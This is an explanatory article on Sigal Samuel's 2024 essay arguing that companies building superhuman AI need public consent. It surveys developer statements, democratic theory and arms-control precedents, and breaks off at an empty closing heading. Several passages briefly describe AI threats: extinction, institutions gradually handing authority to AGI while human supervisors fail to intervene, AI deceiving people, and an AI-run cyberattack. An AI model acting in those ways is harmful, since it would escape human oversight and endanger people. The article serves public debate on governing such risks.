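# Sigal Samuel's argument that AI companies need public consent to build superhuman AI

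## How the question of permission arose before the essay

In October 2024 Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at the American news site Vox, argued in an essay that companies trying to build artificial intelligence that surpasses human beings should first get the public's permission. Samuel does not object to AI as a whole. In the passage headed *Our use is our consent* (2024), Samuel praises translation software and the system that solved protein folding, a problem that had stumped biologists for fifty years. The complaint is only about the attempt to build a general reasoning machine that outdoes people, and about who gets to decide on it. Samuel argues that a decision affecting everyone belongs to everyone. Much of the essay answers the objections that using a chatbot already counts as consent, that the public knows too little to be asked, and that nobody can stop innovation anyway.

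Samuel worked in philosophy and religion before turning to AI. WPR's *Sigal Samuel*, a short biography from the radio station, lists a philosophy degree from McGill University and time as religion editor of The Atlantic. Samuel now writes for Vox's Future Perfect, a section with a strong interest in ethics, and Interfaith America's *Sigal Samuel* says the job covers AI, neuroscience and their ethical implications. Samuel drew on that background in religion in 2023, writing that anyone who listens closely to Silicon Valley's talk of AI will hear echoes of religion. The Chautauquan Daily's *For Interfaith Lecture Series, 'Vox' writer Sigal Samuel to trace intertwining* (2024) covered the same theme when Samuel came to lecture on it.

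### The terms

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as translation or predicting protein shapes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though some writers set the bar at the average person and others set it well above. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every field.

Samuel asks for public consent to "AGI" in some passages and refers to "superintelligent AI" in others, without clearly distinguishing the two. The difference matters to the argument because a machine about as capable as a typical office worker could disrupt the labour market, but the gravest dangers Samuel names, the end of humanity or its subjection to another species, are much easier to connect with a machine more capable than any human.

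Legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to hold power, as distinct from the quality of its decisions. A stranger who took over a town might run it very well, but the residents could still ask who had put the stranger in charge. The demand for permission is a demand for legitimacy, so a company can't fully meet it by showing that its products are safe, useful, or popular.

### What the developers said

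People inside the industry had raised the matter years before Samuel did. The most prominent was Sam Altman, who in 2015 ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, and helped to found OpenAI at the end of that year. His blog post from that February, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other dangers, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everybody. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) records that he told a conference that June that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", with great companies in the meantime. That remark sounds half like a joke, but the blog post sounds serious. Asked what he would do in President Obama's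 place, Altman suggested spending perhaps $100 billion on safety research, which addresses bad outcomes but leaves open who should be taking the risk.

Altman raised that question the following year. In October 2016, The New Yorker ran "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny", a long profile by Tad Friend that Lashinsky (2016) called remarkable in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI was planning a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that if he weren't involved himself, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?"

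The remark states the legitimacy complaint plainly, and it came from a founder of the company most exposed to it. The complaint applies even if OpenAI makes good choices. OpenAI never set up the board Altman had planned. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a 2026 opinion piece, lists the eight people then on OpenAI's existing board, among them Altman, the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a computer scientist, and accuses Altman of having lied. The evidence doesn't establish that, because Altman spoke of a plan, and companies drop plans for many reasons. The plan does show that OpenAI's leadership saw the problem early, but without the planned board, that awareness changed little about who held power.

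Altman later offered a different arrangement. When an interviewer pressed him on who should decide, he answered that society should. According to the magazine The New Atlantis, he proposed that representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions write a document stating what an AI system should do, what it shouldn't do and what it should never touch. Developers such as OpenAI would work under it. This is a retreat from 2016 in one respect, since the delegates would come from governments and institutions instead of being elected to a board by voters. The scheme also covers only the behaviour of a system that the companies are already building, not whether they should build it.

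Meanwhile, Altman's account of the stakes grew to cover the economy as well as human survival. He described what OpenAI was making as "magic intelligence in the sky", a phrase Samuel's essay quotes to show how far this ambition went beyond an ordinary tool. In a 2023 article excerpted in Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don't Want "Super AI"* (2023), Samuel reported that chief executives like Altman readily said AGI might cause mass unemployment, break the economic system and change the whole world order, if it didn't make humanity extinct first.

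These statements considerably strengthen the case Samuel went on to make. A critic who can quote a company saying that its product may overturn the economy doesn't first have to prove the claim or make it plausible, and can go straight to asking what gave the company the right to try. One can reply that founders have commercial reasons to exaggerate the power of what they sell, and that asking permission for a fantasy is pointless. But this reply is awkward for the companies, because they would have to disown their own forecasts to use it.

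Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, put the question in terms of permission when addressing the United Nations Security Council on 18 July 2023. *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, the text of the speech that Clark published, opens with the claim that the world cannot leave AI development solely to private companies. Clark asked the delegates to think of AI as a kind of labour that a narrow class of firms produces and anyone can buy and sell at the speed of a computer. Whoever can sell a substitute for human work gains political influence. In an introductory note, Clark added that solving safety without solving this concentration of power might leave a society so unstable that the safety would matter little. That separates the quality of the technology from the standing of the people who control it, much as the definition of legitimacy does. The speech made the more modest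 practical recommendation that governments invest in ways to test and evaluate AI systems so that they could hold developers to account.

A month later, on 21 August 2023, Clark published a list of confusing things about AI in *Import AI 337*. Clark ended the list by asking, "How much permission do AI developers need to get from society before irrevocably changing ..." (Clark, 2023). Clark's example was the 2010s, when social networks and ride-hailing companies such as Uber released systems and scaled them aggressively with little regard for the societies they were changing. Clark called this "permissionless invention", described it as Silicon Valley's implicitly preferred way of working, and asked whether AI should be developed the same way.

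Clark left the question unanswered, and other items on the list partly explain why. In the item just before it, Clark noted that a great deal of scientific progress has come from odd people with unpopular ideas, and wondered whether the wish for more orderly progress reflects political taste more than logic. In another, Clark worried that people who are very confident about the dangers of AI grow comfortable with authoritarian remedies. Clark was also uneasy about being one of a small set of people deciding how things "should" work, since many frightening things have started that way, but thought that staying silent would also be a political act. The newsletter is therefore good evidence that a leading developer considered the need for permission an open question in 2023, but poor evidence that Clark thought companies must stop until they had it.

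People at both companies kept making such statements after Samuel's essay. In a talk printed in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025), Clark said that the rest of the world deserved a vote. OpenAI called for democratic processes, not AI labs alone, to settle key decisions about AI, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI frames AGI as a political and economic question*.

### Samuel's first version

Samuel first made the case in September 2023, a few weeks after Clark's newsletter, in a Vox article titled "AI that's smarter than humans? Americans say a firm 'no thank you.'" The article responded to a new poll in which 63 percent of American voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In the paragraphs that Mind Matters excerpts, Samuel begins with enthusiasts' promises of cures for diseases, cleaner energy, higher productivity and perhaps less global poverty. Enthusiasts also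 promise an American lead over China, which Samuel compares to the logic of a nuclear arms race. But Samuel writes that the public mood had changed. Americans had watched what social media did over the previous decade, had come to distrust technology executives, and no longer assumed that technical progress is good.

The article already contains much of the later argument. A summary of it, *A recent poll reveals that 63% of Americans believe AI regulation should actively prevent superintelligent AI*, lists a call for democratic input, the precedent of international treaties, and the view that the public should set the direction of policy and leave the specifics to others. It also lists a doubt about "permissionless invention", the phrase from Clark's newsletter.

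The 2023 article's objection to AGI, however, is that most people oppose it, while the 2024 essay's is that nobody asked them. A swing in the polls would remove the first objection. The second would remain even if the public were divided or hadn't thought about the matter, because people still wouldn't have given permission. Samuel still cites polls in 2024, but the argument no longer depends on them.

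### A "democratic greenlight"

Between Samuel's two pieces, two other writers gave the idea a fuller basis in democratic theory. Seth Lazar is a professor of philosophy at the Australian National University. Alex Pascal worked on AI and democracy in the Biden White House until June 2023 and then became a senior fellow at Harvard's Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation. They published a first version of their essay on 13 February 2024, as Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, and the Ash Center issued a revised one in March, as Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*. (The cover of the Ash Center version reads March 2023, evidently a misprint, since the text looks back on that year.)

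They define AGI as a computational system that can perform any cognitive function humans now perform, at least as well as the median human. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, and in early 2024 they judged existing systems to be undoubtedly far below it, except perhaps in language. They still thought the question was urgent, because the builders expected to succeed within two to five years and a public that waited for proof might lose its chance to shape the result. Their argument applies even if talk of AGI is hype, because they want democracies to examine the pursuit of AGI, which was real in 2024 whether or not it would succeed.

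Lazar and Pascal argue that in a democracy the people are sovereign and govern together as equals, at least through their representatives. AGI could reshape the economy, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. Its arrival isn't inevitable, and at present a few people at very few companies are choosing to bring it about. No board of directors can represent everyone whose life AGI would transform, even a board designed to put the public interest ahead of profit. Lazar and Pascal conclude that letting companies pursue AGI on their own authority is undemocratic. They call this self-evident, but democracies routinely let firms develop disruptive products without a vote. The conclusion depends on the premise that AGI would exceed every earlier innovation in its effects, and a reader who doubts that premise has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

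Public debate up to then had been about guardrails, measures that shape AI development to reduce harms and risks. Lazar and Pascal regard these as necessary but not sufficient, because developers could pass every safety test a government imposed without the public ever having been asked whether AGI should exist. They therefore call for a "democratic greenlight", a prior decision on whether to go ahead at all. The decision could be no, and they point to human cloning as a technology that societies have managed to hold back.

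Lazar and Pascal would not accept that a legislature gives enough permission for AGI by regulating it and letting it proceed. They write of publics that "explicitly and affirmatively decide" in favour, and they describe the course of events in 2024 as a choice that societies were making by default.

Lazar and Pascal would not accept consultation run by the developers either. OpenAI was by then supporting a grant programme called Democratic Inputs into AI, which a panellist at the OpenAI Forum praised as a way to bring a wide array of perspectives into the company's decisions. Lazar and Pascal grant that such efforts had led to noteworthy improvements, but they object that whoever accepts inputs also controls the agenda and decides where inputs are welcome. They argue that the public interest will conflict with the return on investment at many points on the way to AGI, such as the choice of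 training data. With tens of billions of dollars already invested, they expect the return on investment to take priority. Their example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he was back within days. If a public did consent, they would want deep democratic oversight of the companies, alongside a well-funded public developer of AI with no profit motive.

Lazar and Pascal's last reason for keeping the two questions apart is that AGI might pass every safety test and still be bad for democracy. A system better than most people at all cognitive tasks would probably also be better at designing and enforcing rules. Schools, workplaces and government agencies would have good reasons to hand it such work, then to let it choose which tasks to pursue, and eventually to let it set their priorities. This could happen without any machine rebelling. In their view, keeping humans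 nominally in charge wouldn't prevent it, because decades of work on automation suggest that people who only supervise a machine fail to step in at the critical moment. Safety rules address what the system does to people, but not how much of their own authority people hand over to it, and Lazar and Pascal hold that only the public can legitimately make that choice.

They leave mostly open what a greenlight would look like in practice. They don't say whether a vote in a national legislature would be enough or whether the question should go directly to the people, or what one country's approval would mean for people in other countries, who would live with the same technology.

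## The 2024 essay's argument, step by step

Samuel did not set the argument out formally, but the reasoning behind the essay's replies to critics comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that surpasses human beings would affect everyone, and could wipe out humanity or make it subservient to another species.
2. Everyone should have a part in deciding what touches everyone.
3. The public has not agreed to the building of such AI.
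4. So the companies trying to build it lack the permission they need.

The three objections apply to different parts of this reasoning. If using a chatbot counts as consent, the third premise is false. If the public knows too little to judge, the second premise is false, at least for new technology. If nobody can halt innovation, the conclusion may be true but makes no practical difference.

The argument needs its first premise to be as extreme as it sounds. Samuel concedes that a few individuals gave the world the printing press, the telegraph, electricity and the internet without public consent, but sets AGI apart because none of those inventions threatened to end humanity or subject it to a different species. Mass unemployment alone wouldn't set AGI apart, since electricity and the internet also remade economies. A reader who expects AGI to be disruptive but survivable can therefore accept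 most of the essay and still ask why AGI needs public consent when electricity didn't.

### Using a chatbot and approving AGI

Samuel argues that widespread use of AI does not necessarily show public consent, though some people treat figures such as ChatGPT's 100 million active users two months after its launch as approval. She says consent ordinarily means informed consent, which is agreement given freely by someone who understands what they are agreeing to. In medicine, for example, a signature counts for little if the doctor hid the risks or the patient had no real choice. Samuel thinks that AI users often lack both the information and the freedom to give this kind of consent.

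Samuel uses energy as an example of what users don't know about AI. Few know that generative AI consumes so much energy that Google and Microsoft are going back on their climate pledges. That matters far less than extinction, and users need to understand what these systems might become. Public knowledge is limited there too. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that just under half of American adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people.

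On freedom, Samuel admits to using X only because it seems necessary for journalism, and cites a survey in which many young people wished social media had never existed but felt pressure to use it. Samuel calls this coercion, which is too strong. Nobody threatens a journalist who leaves X, and by Samuel's standard most people are coerced into using email. But the pressure is real. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported in 2023 that American college students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for a month while their fellow students stayed on it, but would pay about $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave. People can sensibly use a product they wish didn't exist, so the number of users doesn't show that they welcomed it.

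Even free and well-informed use of a chatbot is consent only to the chatbot, just as a patient who agrees to a blood test hasn't agreed to surgery. Customers might be said to support work on AGI knowingly, since their subscriptions help pay for it, but they can't agree on behalf of their neighbours. In the same survey, 44 percent of adults had used AI minimally or not at all, and they would have to live with AGI too. This defeats the objection, whatever one thinks about coercion.

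The line Samuel draws between narrow AI and AGI is less clear than the essay suggests. Samuel counts copy editing and writing code from plain English among the benefits of narrow AI, but the systems that do these things are general-purpose chatbots, which the companies regard as steps towards AGI. The public might therefore lose some of what Samuel wants to keep if it refuses AGI. Other critics avoid this problem by objecting to more than AGI. The opinion piece in Truthdig complains that the companies never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, a report by a research group critical of the industry, focuses on OpenAI's unaccountable power rather than on whether ChatGPT is useful.

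Informed consent works less well as a description of what the companies should obtain. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Altman, Häggström writes, has asked very few or none of the eight billion people a new model might endanger.

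Each passenger in the taxi can refuse, however. If every person on Earth had that right, any one of them could block any large project, and technological progress would stop. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that anything weaker than this individual veto doesn't count as informed consent, because individuals couldn't opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical idea doesn't suit engineering on this scale. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

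Samuel makes the same shift from individual consent to a collective decision without saying so. Her reply about chatbots relies on each individual's consent, but at the end of the essay she calls for a decision by everyone. A collective decision can bind people who voted against it.

### Broad aims and technical detail

The second objection is that inventors shouldn't consult a public that can't imagine the invention. Samuel illustrates it with the remark, doubtfully attributed to Henry Ford, that customers would have asked for faster horses. Samuel suggests that earlier inventors decided alone partly because society had too much faith in great men and technical fixes, and partly because, before mass communication, nobody could consult a whole population. The last explanation fits the printing press but not the internet, whose designers lived in an age of television and opinion polls.

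Samuel's better reply divides the work, as the 2023 article did, so that voters choose the broad aims and leave the technical detail to others. The essay quotes Daniel Colson in support. He founded the AI Policy Institute, which describes its purpose as advocating ethical oversight of AI, so this is a campaigner's view. But representative governments also ordinarily divide the work this way in medicine or defence.

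Samuel gives two examples of questions suited to the public. One is whether the government should enforce safety standards before a catastrophe or only punish companies afterwards. The other is whether there are kinds of AI that shouldn't exist at all. A person can answer either question without knowing how a neural network learns.

The division is harder to maintain when someone has to apply the answers. If voters banned AGI, someone would have to decide which systems count as AGI, and the whole ban would depend on that apparently technical judgement. Gizmodo's *'Magic Intelligence in the Sky'* reported that OpenAI's then six-person board would decide when the company had created AGI.

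Risk raises a similar difficulty. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a chance of extinction below 2 percent would not justify halting AI development. This is a value judgement, and in Samuel's view any voter is entitled to make a different one. But Häggström points out that if each new model carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after a few dozen releases. If voters approved a 2 percent risk without specifying whether it applied to each model or to all models combined, it would be unclear what they had approved. Samuel's division can still work in such cases, but only if experts explain the choices and the public can revisit them as the technology changes.

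### The precedents for restraint

Samuel answers the claim that nobody can stop technological progress by listing technologies that people have declined to build or have tightly controlled. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats inevitability as a story that technology's "prophets" promote. In an extract published in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, O'Sullivan argues that people create the appearance of inevitability through choices about funding, attention and legitimacy, and that different choices would lead to different futures.

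Samuel cites several treaties as counterexamples to the claim of impossibility. One would be enough to refute it, though the treaties' record is mixed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and no state has openly done so. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but let five states keep theirs. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Samuel admits that enforcing these treaties is a struggle.

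Many countries outlaw reproductive cloning, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned human being. But limits on editing the human germline, which means making genetic changes that children inherit, have been broken. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The world could withstand that breach, but it might not withstand even one involving AGI if the technology is as dangerous as Samuel fears.

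These cases give weaker support to the claim that the public should decide. Governments negotiated all three treaties. Elected legislatures approved them in the democracies, which is a kind of public authorisation, but Soviet citizens had no comparable say. No one asked the public before building the bomb, either. Häggström recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project studied whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Their report found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", and the test went ahead in July 1945.

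Samuel also mentions people who want democratic deliberation before anyone sends messages to possible extraterrestrials. Astronomers at the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico had already sent such a message in 1974, also without a public vote.

The 1975 Asilomar conference shows the problem most clearly. In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease, and researchers widely complied. The following February, about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to match laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, advised against the riskiest experiments and let most of the others resume. The US government's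 1976 research guidelines built on their work.

Samuel correctly credits the researchers behind the Asilomar conference with organising a moratorium, but the conference itself largely ended it. Scientists had paused their own work for some months, then went ahead under rules they had drafted. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Forty years later, Sheila Jasanoff, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* that the organisers had also narrowed the agenda to laboratory hazards, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. In Lazar and Pascal's terms, Asilomar produced guardrails but did not seek a greenlight.

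A better precedent for Samuel came soon afterwards, in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work and asked for a halt to the riskier experiments. The council appointed a review board of non-specialist residents, who spent months hearing from scientists on both sides. The board recommended that the research proceed with safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council wrote these into law in 1977. The council had the power to refuse, and the residents were able to follow the science, but the decision covered only laboratories in one city.

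### What touches all

Samuel closes with "What touches all should be decided by all," and calls it an old Roman proverb. It began as a rule about guardians, in a law that the emperor Justinian issued in 531. When a child had several guardians, any one of them could approve ordinary business, but an act that would end the guardianship itself, such as certain adoptions, needed the approval of every guardian because it touched them all alike. That distinction suits Samuel's argument rather well, since Samuel accepts useful tools without a vote and asks for one only when humanity's whole position is at stake.

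Medieval church lawyers made the rule into a general principle, and kings found it useful when they wanted taxes. Edward I of England quoted it when summoning the clergy to Parliament in 1295. But the Latin verb means "approve", which is weaker than "decide", and in practice kings could give people even less say. In a passage reproduced in michaelgheller's *Gaines Post 'Legal Thought'*, the historian Gaines Post explains that the government ordered English knights to bring full powers to consent to what the king would do in his court and council. Post compares the knights to a party in a lawsuit, who must accept the court's interpretation of the law. Samuel's version of the maxim is far more democratic.

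Philosophers now call the idea the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin set out its main difficulty in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. Whom a decision affects depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. Suppose a town is voting on a dam that would take water from farmers downstream. The farmers are affected only if the town builds the dam, but the town has to decide who can vote before it knows the result. It can't just include everyone affected by the options on the ballot, because somebody had to choose those options, and that choice needs a rightful electorate too. Goodin's solution is to include everyone any possible decision might affect, which would give almost everybody in the world a say in almost everything.

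For most policies that is absurd. AGI is an unusually easy case because, if Samuel's first premise is true, it could affect everybody, so there is no dispute over whom to include. But then the electorate is the world's population, which neither an American poll nor a vote in Congress can represent. Samuel moves from American opinion to global treaties without explaining how American opinion could authorise them.

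### Good results and rightful authority

Samuel demands legitimacy, which implies that a company that built AGI without public consent would have done wrong even if everything went well. Lazar (2024) explains why that might be so in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, which asks what people use power for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. Good results can justify only what the power is used for. Proper procedures limit how the powerful act and let others hold them to account. The right to govern, which Lazar calls authority, has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

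Lazar's example is Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Lazar thinks its rulings are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but the board has no authority to govern because it exists only by Facebook's choice. Lazar makes a similar point about companies that advertise their success in aligning AI with human values. At best, alignment improves what the systems do, but the companies still decide questions of safety by themselves.

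A company might reply that it forces nobody to do anything. Lazar tests that reply with an imaginary online city, Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes every forbidden act impossible. The city needs no laws or penalties because nobody can disobey. Its residents could still ask what right the designers have to choose which acts to rule out.

The lecture doesn't settle Samuel's case, though. Lazar writes about systems that already stand between people, such as search engines, social networks and chatbots, and defines governing as settling, carrying out and enforcing the norms of a community. Training a new model in a data centre isn't obviously governing anyone. Lazar also grants that people may act as they like within a domain that is properly theirs, and a company could claim that building things with its investors' money is such a domain. Samuel has to answer with the first premise again,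 that no company's private business extends to the survival of everybody else. Lazar also makes an exception for unaccountable power in a grave emergency, which a company could try to claim by pointing to foreign rivals.

### What would count as permission

"Permission" could mean that companies consult the public, that elected bodies authorise the project, or that the people can veto it directly, for instance in a referendum. Companies have already tried consultation. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) call Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped to write principles for a model, initial steps in a promising direction. But in both, as in OpenAI's grant programme, the company still makes the decision.

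The readings are easy to confuse because almost everyone in the debate speaks in favour of democracy. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a constant theme of his essays was the need for AI to be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) replied about the race to AGI, "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Amodei's wording allows for building the technology first and governing it afterwards. Lovely complains that nobody authorised the attempt and, separately, predicts that the public would refuse.

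A company could satisfy some of Samuel's wording by consulting the public. Samuel speaks of "democratic input", for example, and says that it is wrong to ignore the public's general wishes. But Samuel also wants the public to say whether certain kinds of AI should exist at all, and there would be little point in asking if a refusal couldn't stop the work. The essay never mentions a referendum. It leaves the details of policy to others, and the precedents it cites are mostly treaties and legal restrictions. Authorisation by elected bodies, following aims that the public has set, fits the text best, although Samuel never says which body would give permission, what majority it would need or how long the permission would last. The essay also doesn't answer Jack Clark's 2023 question of how much permission developers need.

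## Objections to a consent requirement, and the answers

Few critics, if any, have answered Samuel's essay by name. The blogger Andy Masley argues in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic* against letting majorities decide which technologies other people may use, but he is replying to opponents of chatbots and data centres. O'Sullivan and the AI Now Institute criticise how the industry talks about superintelligence, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was mostly answering television interviewers. Their arguments are still relevant to her essay and raise difficulties that Samuel's replies about public ignorance and inevitability don't cover.

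### A town votes on a mosque

Masley describes two ideas of democracy. Under the pluralist one, people with very different beliefs share control of their government, but none of them can force the rest to live by a contested view of the good life. For example, the Christian majority in the United States can't make anyone go to church, despite its voting power. Under what Masley calls homogenizing democracy, politics means finding out what the good majority values and making everyone else conform.

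Masley's example is a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim. The Muslims want to buy land and build a mosque. If the town votes on everything anyone builds there, the mosque will probably lose, because most voters think Islam is a false religion that sends people to hell. The vote would be democratic in form, but it would take away a freedom the Muslims ought to have.

About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. Masley thinks a product should obviously be allowed to exist if a quarter of people like it, half hate it and the rest don't care. This is a sound objection to banning chatbots for being unpopular. It also applies to Samuel's 2023 article, which relied on a poll. It applies less to the 2024 essay, where Samuel asks for consent only to something far more powerful than a chatbot.

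Masley doesn't extend the objection to a machine that might kill everyone. Masley worries about risks, including extinction, that citizens never agreed to and would stop if they could, and thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons. Catholics can go on being Catholic after a mosque is built, but nobody can opt out of a machine that might kill everyone, so its builders are the ones imposing their idea of a good future on other people.

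The Catholic voters could say something similar, however. If they sincerely believe the mosque will send people to hell, they fear a harm worse than extinction, and their fear still shouldn't settle the matter. A public veto therefore needs evidence that people of different faiths and outlooks can examine. There is more evidence of this kind for the danger from superhuman AI than for damnation, because researchers can study how models behave and some of the companies' own leaders accept that the danger is real. But there is less than for the danger from nuclear weapons, whose effects nobody disputes. Masley also complains that most of the wild stories about data centres ruining nearby towns prove unfounded when checked. People who already want a ban easily find a harm to justify it, and supporters of a consent requirement have to guard against that.

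Masley does not care what the Taliban think about the values that chatbots express, because they can simply not use the product. Masley makes an exception for a world in which AI determines almost everything that happens on Earth, and promises to "circle back with the Taliban" if that comes about. Samuel is writing about something close to that world, so Masley comes near to accepting the all-affected principle in the case where Samuel most needs it.

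The consent principle would be hard to live by. Masley quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, on the outside ethics board that Google set up in 2019. The board had no legal power to block anything, and one of its nine members was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who had made hostile remarks about gay and transgender people. Protesters campaigned against the appointment, other members resigned, and the board collapsed within a week. A world electorate would include a great many people with similar views, and a public mandate would give them votes rather than a seat on an advisory panel.

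### Consent to what?

Voters would also need to know what they were voting on. The AI Now Institute argues that the lack of a clear definition or timescale for AGI makes its merits hard to contest. One of its examples is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which treated AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. That standard might include a very profitable advertising system and would exclude an AI that reasoned better than every scientist but lost money.

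Samuel adds to the vagueness about what the public would be consenting to by switching between AGI and superintelligence. But that vagueness doesn't let the companies proceed without consent, just as a surgeon who can't describe an operation, and so can't get the patient's consent, isn't allowed to perform it.

The problem is more serious for a ban, which needs a clear boundary. Governments have tended to use the amount of computation used to train a model as a stand-in for its ability. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The public could approve or refuse everything above such a threshold, but someone would have to keep moving it, since better methods let developers get more ability out of the same computation.

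O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in a December 2025 essay that executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. He suggests that this role serves their interests because it requires enormous investment, very little regulation and concentrated authority. Meanwhile, he says, the discussion leaves out the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm directs. The AI Now Institute similarly says that warnings about extinction make flawed products sound all-powerful, which encourages people to buy them.

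Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people who wanted "regulatory capture" of scaring everyone so that regulation would kill off open-source models (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He was responding in November 2025 to Anthropic's report of a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help. A permission requirement could kill off open-source models if only the richest companies could afford to apply.

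Some of this criticism applies to Samuel. The essay repeats Altman's phrase "magic intelligence in the sky", and its demand for consent to AGI does nothing for the warehouse worker. But O'Sullivan objects to such talk because companies use it to exclude the public, while Samuel uses it to argue for giving the public a say. O'Sullivan also complains that once people accept AGI as inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built", and Samuel wants people to ask that same question.

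The suggestion that AGI is mostly a marketing story has also become harder to defend. The AI Now Institute relied on a survey published in March 2025, in which 76 percent of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. By June 2026, as Amodei (2026) observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI was doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier it had struggled to write a single sensible line of code. The companies may still exaggerate, but voters would now be deciding about a real prospect.

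### If rivals go ahead

A country's voters can refuse AGI only for their own country. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this objection in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that China could catch up quickly by stealing American labs' secrets. He wanted the United States to keep a comfortable lead, partly to give it time to make the systems safe. If he is right, Americans who voted no might still face the same danger from a system controlled by a foreign government.

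Competition with hostile rivals gives voters a reason to say yes, but it doesn't show that their consent is unnecessary. Parliaments still vote on military budgets when rivals are arming. The argument also doesn't favour private companies. Aschenbrenner himself thought it absurd to expect the US government to let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence, and predicted a government project instead.

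A race between AI companies can still make a vote worthless by leaving voters no acceptable way to refuse. O'Sullivan writes that "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness" as each company justifies going faster by pointing to a less careful competitor.

One solution is for a country to make its restraint depend on that of others. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett examined how the Montreal Protocol of 1987 did this for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty took effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. It also restricted members' trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became more costly as more countries joined. Voters could likewise agree to stop building superhuman AI if the other leading developers do.

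Barrett's earlier work is less encouraging. In a 1994 model of treaties that no outside authority enforces, he found that large numbers of countries will cooperate only when they gain little more than they would by acting separately. When the gains are large, each country is more tempted to let others make the sacrifice.

Military technology adds the problem of inspection. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help an enemy, so rivals often refuse them. But in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and accepted resident inspectors at a missile plant in each country. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Training runs are harder to count than missiles, though inspectors could start with large data centres,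 which are hard to hide. They would then have to find out what the chips inside were doing without learning a rival's secrets.

Amodei has changed his mind on this question. In February 2026, he told CBS News that America might eventually need fully autonomous weapons because its adversaries might have them, though he rejected a "total race to the bottom" (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). By 13 September, he was saying, "We need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). This makes it harder for American companies to say that slowing down is out of the question, though it isn't evidence of what China would do.

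### Slow lawmakers and private firms

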